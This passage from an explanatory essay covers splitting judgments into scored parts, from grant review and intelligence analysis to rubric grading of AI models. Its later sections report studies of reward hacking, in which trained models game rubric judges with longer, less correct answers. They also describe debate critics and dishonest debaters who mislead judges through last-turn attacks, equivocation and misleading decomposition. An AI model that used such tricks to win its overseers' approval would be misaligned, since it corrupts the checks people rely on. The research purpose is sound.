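| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| The value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

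Only five of the 29 psychologists in the first study did better than equal weights. In the fourth study, the 0.19 for people is based on 23 students, because the admissions committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

The ellipses are the most relevant case for interactions between features. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so the importance of each feature depended on the other two. A plain sum of the features still came very close to these values, because more of any feature always meant a higher value.

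But a close fit across many cases doesn't guarantee the best choice among a few. In the earlier example of four medical projects and two grants, every project also added value whatever else the funder paid for, but choosing by the sum still gave the wrong pair.

Dawes also describes a 1970s dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. The police wanted a new one that would stop an attacker more reliably, opponents said it would cause worse injuries, and both sides brought ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, split the question between the policymakers and the experts. The policymakers said what a bullet should achieve, which came down to stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three points without deciding how much each point mattered.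 The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones.

The chosen bullet stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Splitting the judgment worked well because the experts had been arguing about social policy and the policymakers about ballistics, and afterwards each group answered the questions it knew about. The weights had a limited effect because only eight bullets were not inferior to another, and any sensible weighting would have chosen one of them.

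### What the formulas need

Dawes concludes that a good prediction depends on choosing the right variables and then adding them up. Adding is the easier step, because people first have to decide which facts matter and whether more of each is good or bad, and they often have to turn what they see into numbers.

Dawes also reports a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a series of features for each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. A formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs but could not combine them into an accurate overall rating.

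Nobody could have discovered this without knowing when the patients died. The comparisons with grades and job performance also required known outcomes. Statisticians also need roughly 15 or 20 past cases per variable to estimate good weights. Equal weights avoid that requirement, but without outcomes nobody can tell whether someone picked the wrong variables.

Dawes knew that his outcomes were short-term and not very profound. He argued that distant outcomes are harder to predict for everyone, that nobody had given a reason why experts should suffer less from this than formulas, and that critics had had 25 years to produce a counterexample. That is a good reply about admissions, where the files contain test scores and grades. It is less convincing about research directions, because the most important fact about a proposal may be how promising the idea is, and that "variable" is already an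 overall judgment. (The same problem affects one of his own studies, in which the truth to predict was the teachers' overall impression of each student.)

Formulas also have a weaker record in medical diagnosis than in hiring. Few studies compare rules for diagnosing a particular disease with doctors' judgment, and in those studies the rules have rarely done better. Often one of the two misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

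### Scoring grant proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came close to adopting the mechanical method for grant proposals. In the mid-1990s, an NIH subcommittee recommended that reviewers score a proposal's significance, approach and feasibility separately and give no overall score. If anyone needed a single number, a formula would combine the three scores, preferably by averaging them.

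The NIH refused to adopt part-by-part ratings, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) then tested them in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. People at scientific conventions rated talks with either one overall score or a score on each of five criteria. In four of six sessions, the raters who used criteria agreed with each other more, and three of these differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, with posters, the raters who used criteria also agreed more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

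Agreement is useful to a funder because it makes the decision depend less on who reviews a proposal. But it doesn't show that the ratings are right, since reviewers who scored talks by counting the slides would agree perfectly. Some of the gain in agreement also comes from adding five scores together, because their errors partly cancel if those errors are partly unrelated.

From 2009, NIH reviewers scored proposals on five criteria and then gave an overall impact score that no formula tied to the other five. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, analysed 71,651 proposals that had both kinds of score. The criterion scores explained about 75% of the variation in the overall scores. Approach, meaning the quality of the methods, counted most. On an overall scale from 10 to 90, a proposal that scored one point better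 for approach scored 7.6 points better overall. The corresponding differences were 3.4 points for significance, 1.4 for innovation, 1.0 for the investigators and close to zero for the research environment.

Proposals that were good on both approach and significance also did slightly better than the two scores would predict separately, as one would expect if careful methods are worth more when the question matters. For a proposal one point better than average on both, the separate effects add up to 11 points, and the interaction between them adds less than one.

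A weighted sum of the criterion scores matches NIH reviewers' overall scores fairly well, but reviewers may not reach the overall score by adding. A reviewer who likes a proposal may raise all its criterion scores to match, which would produce the same figures. The criterion scores do correlate with one another, at 0.55 to 0.75. The 25% of variation in overall scores that the weighted sum doesn't explain could reflect insights that the criteria miss, or the kind of inconsistency that makes experts less accurate than formulas. Only a comparison with how the research turned out could show which.

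Replacing the overall score with a formula would also leave some problems unsolved. *NIH peer review*, another analysis of NIH scores, found that differences in the criterion scores completely account for the gap in overall scores between black and white applicants. Whatever its cause, the gap is already present in the criterion scores, so a formula would carry it into the total.

### The simplified framework of 2025

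For most research proposals due from January 25, 2025, the NIH has grouped the five criteria into three factors. According to its *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025), these are whether the project should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place. Reviewers score the first two from 1 (best) to 9, but for the third they only judge whether the team and its institution are good enough. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the change should focus reviewers on scientific merit and reduce the influence of reputation.

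The NIH kept the overall impact score and ask reviewers to consider all three factors when they give it. Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, a presentation for applicants at Florida State University, explains that in practice the overall score can no longer be better than the score for importance. A project that scores 4 for importance and 1 for rigour can get no better than 4 overall.

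A weighted average can't express such a rule, because excellent methods would always make up for some lack of importance. With equal weights, this project would get 2.5. The limit is a sensible way to treat a necessary condition, like the requirement that the city can afford the tram. It also discourages the earlier habit of letting approach dominate. The scores alone can't show whether the limit leads the NIH to fund better research.

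### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Outcomes are hard to obtain in research because somebody has to do the work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assigned them at random to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that other reviewers had given the ideas alone.

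| Score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas beforehand, but their scores fell significantly more afterwards. They ended up below the human ideas, though there were so few projects that this final difference could be due to chance. For most measures, the before and after scores were only weakly related.

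Scoring the parts would not have kept a funder from overrating the AI ideas. Before anyone tried the ideas, the average of the scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness put the AI ideas 1.1 points ahead, slightly more than their 0.8-point lead in the overall scores. Afterwards, the same average put them about half a point behind. The part scores and the overall scores were wrong in the same direction because the reviewers had seen only proposals.

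Reviewers who commented before the work began often assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Nearly all the reviewers who commented afterwards considered whether the method had worked. They also noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. These comments suggest that a better list of pieces could have included some of these problems, since a reader can see from a proposal that a method will need a lot of computing, but not whether it will work.

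One AI idea shows how a high score for one part can depend on another part. The plan was for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer named this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised that change. How exciting the idea was depended on whether the human evaluation was feasible, but the excitement score did not reflect this. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, and leaving them out of the analysis didn't change the overall result.

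The novelty scores are odd because the AI ideas lost a full point even though the researchers had to keep the proposed methods unchanged. Perhaps reviewers recognised similarities to earlier work once they saw the details, or perhaps disappointing results made the whole idea seem less original. If the second explanation is right, reviewers did not judge novelty independently of the results.

Si and colleagues studied only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and the AI system they used is now old, so the gap between human and AI ideas may have changed. The difficulty of rating untried ideas has probably changed less. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. A funder who lets models score the parts should check their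 novelty scores especially carefully.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies split judgments using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. This should stop analysts from collecting support for their first guess.

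Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using information from which the researchers could calculate the right answer. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. Those who used the method were better at telling which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. They were also less coherent, meaning that probabilities that should have added up to 100% were further from doing so.

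Simple arithmetic helped much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the mean error by 61%. As with hiring, people contributed useful judgments, and a calculation combined those judgments better than the people did.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked at analysts' written work. Analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses didn't follow all the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced bias towards a favoured explanation was mixed. In a later experiment, reported in *Improving probability judgment in intelligence analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that the method didn't improve accuracy and made judgments less coherent. Splitting the question according to the rules of probability didn't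 improve accuracy either.

One likely reason is that a mark for "inconsistent" doesn't record how strongly the evidence counts. Suppose an attack and a military exercise are equally likely at first, and an analyst has three independent reports. The army has moved blood supplies to the border, which is ten times as likely before an attack. Radio traffic is normal and officers' families are still living near the border, each of which is 1.5 times as likely before an exercise. The table has two marks against an attack and one against an exercise, so someone who counts marks will expect an exercise. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 10 to 2.25, or more than 4 to 1, in favour of an attack. Heuer told analysts to consider how well each item distinguishes the explanations, but they still have to do this in their heads.

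The experiments used an artificial puzzle and supplied all the evidence. In real work, the table may help analysts think of an explanation they had missed or show a colleague how they reached a conclusion. The experiments didn't measure either benefit, but they give agencies good reason not to assume that the method makes probabilities more accurate.

### Delaying the overall judgment

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which keeps the overall judgment but leaves it until the end. Suppose a funder is considering a large new research centre. Before anyone studies the application, the committee agrees on a handful of assessments, such as the importance of the questions, the strength of the team and the realism of the budget. People make each assessment from the facts and, as far as possible, without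 knowing the conclusions on the others. They compare the centre with similar cases, for example by saying that its budget is more realistic than three quarters of those the funder has seen.

The committee then discusses the assessments one at a time and records a rating for each. It discusses whether to fund the centre only after all the ratings are recorded. Members see the ratings together and may use their intuition, without having to follow a formula.

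The procedure guards against the *halo effect*, in which an early good impression raises the judgments that follow. If the committee first hears a presentation from a charming director, it may then see the budget as more realistic. Someone who assesses the budget without having met the director can't make that mistake.

Kahneman had tried the idea in the 1950s, when he designed interviews for recruits to the Israeli army. As he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he told interviewers to score six traits one after another from factual questions. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than interviewers' impressions had under the old method. To his surprise, the overall score did just as well as the sum.

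This suggests that people can judge the whole well if they examine the parts first. But it is one case, and the support for using the protocol in business or research comes largely from work on job interviews, where outcomes are easy to observe. The results of Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that if a funder has enough past cases to test a formula, letting the committee depart from it after the final discussion will probably lower accuracy. The protocol makes more sense when there are too few past cases to test a formula.

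It also requires people to consider the whole case at the end, which factored cognition tries to avoid. They can notice that the strong team and the important question belong to different halves of the proposal, which checkers who each spend ten minutes and see only one rating could not.

### When the parts and the whole disagree

Suppose project A averages 7.5 across its separate scores and project B averages 6, but the committee prefers B. Averaging the two verdicts would hide the conflict between them, so it is more useful to have each member write down, before any discussion, the fact that makes B better.

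Sometimes a member knows something that none of the pieces covers, for example that A's lead researcher is about to leave. Meehl gave a similar example, in which a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The committee can add the departure as a new piece, ask someone who doesn't know about the dispute to check it, and score A again.

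Members may also point out that the pieces are connected. For example, A's high scores may all assume that one instrument will work. In that case, the rule for combining the scores is wrong even though each score is right.

In other cases the overall judgment needs correcting. A member may admit that B's team gave an excellent talk, or that it comes from a famous laboratory. If the committee has already scored the quality of the team, counting its fame again makes the decision worse. Overall judgment can also fail without such a distraction, as it did when the doctors in the Hodgkin's study combined good observations into a useless rating.

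If nobody can name a reason, the committee can test whether the preference is stable by judging both projects again a few weeks later, in the opposite order and without the applicants' names. If members now prefer A, the first preference was mostly noise. If they still prefer B, they may know something they can't put into words. Kuncel and colleagues report that such unexplained insight usually adds little or nothing to a formula's predictions, but their research concerns measurable outcomes. It seems right to give the preference a little weight, such as letting it decide between projects with similar scores but not overturn a gap of 1.5 points.

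Experience alone won't teach the committee whom to trust. Dawes points out that admissions officers see only how the students they admitted turn out, and a good programme helps those students succeed. The officers then take that success as proof of their judgment. A funder has the same problem, because its grants help the projects it chooses and it never learns what the rejected ones would have achieved.

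The remedy is to record both the score for the parts and the judgment of the whole before deciding and, when they favor different projects, sometimes fund both or choose between them at random. Funders can afford this for small grants. The 43 projects that Si and colleagues commissioned took about 4,400 hours of work, a large effort for a study but within easy reach of a large funder. A city that builds one tram line in thirty years can't run such a trial, but it can ask other cities whether their forecasts or their planners' doubts proved right.

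## Grading AI work with rubrics

In most of those comparisons, people scored the parts. AI developers have far more work to grade than people could read, so they often have a model score the parts using a *rubric*, a list of separately scored criteria whose points add up to one grade. They use the grades to test and train models.

### From criteria to a grade

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure for medical and scientific questions. A language model receives a question with a good reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a grader should be able to check on its own. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers turned these labels into weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

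*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the judge grades two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs medical care at once | 1.0 | Yes | No |
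| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| *Score* | | 59% | 69% |

Answer B wins although it leaves out the most important advice, because three easier criteria together outweigh the essential one.

To train a model, Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16 answers to each question. The judge scored them, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed sum.

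### Replicating papers and answering patients

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics for a much larger task, in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper without seeing the original code. The OpenAI team wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers with one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree, like a claim tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the requirements below it get more specific until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements that an agent either passes or fails. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

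Some requirements concern whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two correlated at only 0.48. The code requirements are the cheapest to check, but they are a poor guide to whether the agent reproduced the paper.

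Each rubric took several weeks to write and review, but a model can then use it to grade attempts cheaply. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours per attempt, or $1,200 at $100 an hour, while the model they chose as judge costs about $66. On hand-graded attempts at five papers, the judge got an F1 score of 0.83. It is less accurate than an expert, but accurate enough to be useful.

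HealthBench, which tests how well AI models respond in health conversations, is larger but has shorter rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026).

Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in which two or more of them judged whether the same answer met the same HealthBench criterion, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). The grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. This makes the model a fair substitute for one physician, but it doesn't show that the model's or the physicians' judgments are correct.

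Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in these verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Most of the rest depends on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out necessary information or was ambiguous, but didn't rise when the medical question was unsettled. Clearer, more complete information would therefore probably reduce disagreement, though missing information and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

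Agreement is much higher when criteria concern plain facts. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, experts checked criteria such as whether a calculated figure was within a set tolerance. They agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

### When the criteria are a judgment

A rubric works best when people can say in advance what counts as success. In a replication, the results to reproduce are already known. PaperBench's rubric trees are meant to be complete, meaning that an agent that meets every requirement has reproduced the paper. Even so, someone had to decide which results matter and how much, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

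These decisions matter more when there is no published result to match. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6. For one case, annotators with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

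People who agree on every criterion and every mark can still disagree about the winner if they weight the criteria differently. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example with two travel plans. With one set of weights, plan A beats plan B by 0.70 to 0.30, and with another set B wins by the same margin. One plan wins under all possible weights only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion. Otherwise, whoever chooses the weights can decide the result.

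It also matters who scores the parts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examines human ratings in which verdicts based on a rater's own scores for the parts contradicted that rater's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The rate rose to 28.8% when the verdicts were based on other raters' average scores. Raters may adjust their scores to fit the answer they already prefer, or they may interpret the criteria differently. Either would be a problem for splitting a judgment among several checkers, because nobody's overall preference would then shape the scores.

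Scores for research directions face both difficulties, and a criterion such as "asks an important question" is itself a holistic judgment.

### Training a model to plan research

Gunjal and colleagues trained models using rubrics, and their best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall grade without a rubric. The advantage was smaller when the judge without a rubric could see a reference answer. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so the HealthBench gain mainly shows that models trained on some rubrics also do better on others. The gain of up to 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions is better evidence of a general improvement.

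Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied the method to research plans and asked experts for their overall opinion of the plans. A model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. The model in training was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of that model from before training then graded the plan against the criteria. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. Since longer plans can cover more criteria, they penalised any plan over 750 words.

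Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared pairs of plans for 100 research goals, one from before training and one from after, with three experts judging each pair. They gave the later plan a higher overall score in 70% of the comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77% |
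| Likely research outcome | 73% |
| Soundness | 73% |
| Clear to carry out | 44% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36% |

This is the best evidence that training on rubrics can improve work whose quality is hard to define. But nobody carried out the plans, so the 73% for outcomes is a forecast. It may be too high, since reviewers in the experiment by Si and colleagues overrated the AI ideas until somebody had tried them. The new plans also did worse on clarity and feasibility, which would matter most to anyone carrying them out.

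The criteria came from papers whose authors had already chosen a solution, and some of the criteria describe that solution. One goal was to design a system that improves the instructions AI models receive for using software tools, and one of its criteria required a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A better plan that used a different method could lose points. The experts rated 84% of criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so a good plan might not meet the other 16%.

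During training, the scores from a copy of the model kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores no longer kept up. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Their final panel of leading models agreed with the experts only a little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

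### Higher scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a score can rise without better work. The judge can apply the rubric wrongly, or the rubric can omit something important. To measure the judge's errors, the researchers had three stronger models recheck criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. With a weak judge in medicine, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these new successes early in training and 65% at the end. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

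A better judge didn't fix the second problem. The three strong models picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but picked the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed after training.

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
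| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

In these rubrics, 90% of the weight is for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% is for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suspect that the rubrics were incomplete, though they didn't test this by adding the missing criteria.

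*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Its researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness is a score on other criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as clearly saying when someone needs emergency care. The training did not use these other criteria.

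| How the training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then added | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, but one grade for the whole answer | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user told the trained model "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers could see the incentive before training, by editing the original model's answers. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Halving the permitted length hardly helped.

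All three kinds of training used the same criteria, so adding up the scores must account for some of the damage. The single grade, which involves no adding, recovered less than two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the criteria were probably at fault too. The original model's high score also slightly overstates how good its answers were, because they were cautious and left most of the other requirements unmet.

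The same kind of training improved writing, and two AI judges without a rubric both preferred the results. But in science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. An AI model's overall preference is therefore not a reliable substitute for the truth either. Neither study had human experts compare whole answers.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some qualities got worse as the total score rose. Its remedy is to compare answers with each other on each quality separately, and to use overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random during training, so a model can't rely on the same ones each time.

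### Lawyers compare whole answers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with overall preferences, using human experts as judges. They had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality by telling it how thorough, precise and nuanced to be. For each task they evaluated, each of 51 lawyers either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the answers two at a time.

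| Result | Rubric | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54% | 67% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A single comparison is only moderately reliable, but about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels, and their errors largely cancelled out. Pooling improved the rubric scores much less. In about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons, the two answers got the same number of points, so the criteria often didn't capture the differences between them.

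These results probably exaggerate the advantage of overall judgment, because the better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the original preference beyond chance. That would reduce the 67% above to about 56%, hardly better than the rubric's 54%. Preferring longer answers can be reasonable, since a careful legal analysis covers more exceptions and takes more words. But the lawyers may have partly rewarded length for its own sake, and a model trained on their preferences could learn to write at length, just as one trained on a rubric does.

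Yang and colleagues also defined quality through their instructions to Claude. The rubrics may have measured something else that matters, such as whether the answer cited the right clause. The experiment shows that a rubric total can miss differences that lawyers notice, but it doesn't show that the lawyers' preferences lead to better legal work.

### Why developers still use rubrics

Other studies found that rubrics brought a model's verdicts closer to people's. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a model compared sets of search results and agreed with human verdicts 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. The people had judged the results on stated qualities such as freshness and authority, which makes this an easier case than judging quality in general. Carefully chosen weights added only 0.3 percentage points over equal ones, as Dawes would have expected, while removing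 the criteria for faults lowered agreement by 6.5 points. In *RubricsTree* (2026), splitting the evaluation of health advice into a tree of yes-or-no questions raised agreement with experts from 0.29 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A rubric also shows what went wrong. If an agent fails to reproduce a paper, PaperBench's tree shows whether the agent never wrote the code or wrote it and got different results. A grader who only reports preferring another attempt tells the agent's developers much less. Another survey titled *SoK*, published in 2026 on grading legal answers, adds that comparing answers doesn't produce a grade that still holds when the other answers change.

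Rubric totals are more reliable when the difference in quality is large. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared AI-written financial documents without knowing which model wrote them. Their preferences closely matched the rubric scores, and most of the pairs they compared had large score gaps. A developer can therefore use a rubric to discard the weakest of a hundred research plans and save the experts' time for choosing among the best.

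OpenAI chose side-by-side comparison for *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, it covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. The expert can consider anything that makes one piece more useful, including qualities nobody thought to list. The comparison isn't completely blind, because models have recognisable habits. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

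Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that recruiting so many experts is too expensive for most organisations. OpenAI therefore released an automated grader with 220 of the tasks, but doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Combining the two

Judges can also compare two answers on each criterion instead of scoring each answer separately. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested this by predicting which of two pieces of code people preferred. Adding up separate scores predicted at most 49.6% of the preferences correctly, while a judge that compared the whole answers predicted about 60%. Comparing criterion by criterion raised this to 61.8%, and improving the criteria and instructions raised it to 66.3%. Much of the accuracy lost in separate scoring may therefore come from grading each answer alone rather than from using criteria.

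Reviewers of research plans could first choose between two whole plans and then give a reason under each criterion. According to the survey of legal grading, nobody has yet tested a similar method, in which graders compare each answer with fixed examples and give a reason for each criterion.

A developer who trains a model on rubric scores also needs a check that isn't used in training. At regular intervals, experts who haven't seen the rubric could compare a small random sample of new outputs with older ones. If the experts start to prefer the older outputs while the score is still rising, the developer should stop training and look for what the rubric omits. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to decide when to stop, but they point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use.

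## When the pieces are chosen to persuade the checker

Most of the bad splits described so far were accidents. But when an AI system chooses the pieces of its own argument and developers reward it whenever the checkers approve, training also rewards mistakes that the checkers miss. This can lead to bad splits even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Which mistakes survive

Suppose a system makes obvious and subtle mistakes equally often. Checkers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of mistake in proportion to how often it got past the checkers.

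| | Share of mistakes that are subtle | Share of mistakes that checkers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 90% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 99% | 11% |

The checkers are as careful as before, and the total number of mistakes may even have fallen. But most of the remaining mistakes are the kind they miss. If the developers tested the checkers on ordinary mistakes, the checkers would still catch half.

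*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this pattern in math problems with known answers. When a model was rewarded only for a judge's approval, its reward kept rising, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. The problem was smaller when two models debated in front of the judge, since each had an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

But a critic can also earn approval dishonestly. In an experiment in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026), one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, a second criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. The proposals became more accurate during training, yet the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When it had two turns, the critic first agreed that the solution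 looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when nobody could reply. The researchers ran each version only once. They think a penalty for spurious criticism might help.

Longer debates may also help. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that adding rounds reduced exploitation of a judge's weaknesses in settings where choosing the highest-scoring answers had caused it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that human judges may be harder to mislead than small models. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave AI models a smaller advantage in persuading people than it gave human persuaders.

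### Debates about floating ice

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a 2019 OpenAI study of dishonest arguments in which people who understood physics stood in for capable AI systems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a tricky question, another defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew little physics had to choose between them. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

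When debaters could write whatever they liked, the judges weren't reliable, even when they were clever, motivated and spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They also used words ambiguously, so that "the iceberg" included the air inside it in one step but meant only the ice in another. Often they split the problem in a misleading way and made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

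The team changed the rules to stop each trick. Debaters had to make short, separate claims, and the judge decided the whole debate on one of them. A debater could question a copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued, which made it hard to change the meaning of "the iceberg" halfway through. People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Later rules also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to examine next. An honest debater could regain those points by exposing a mistake.

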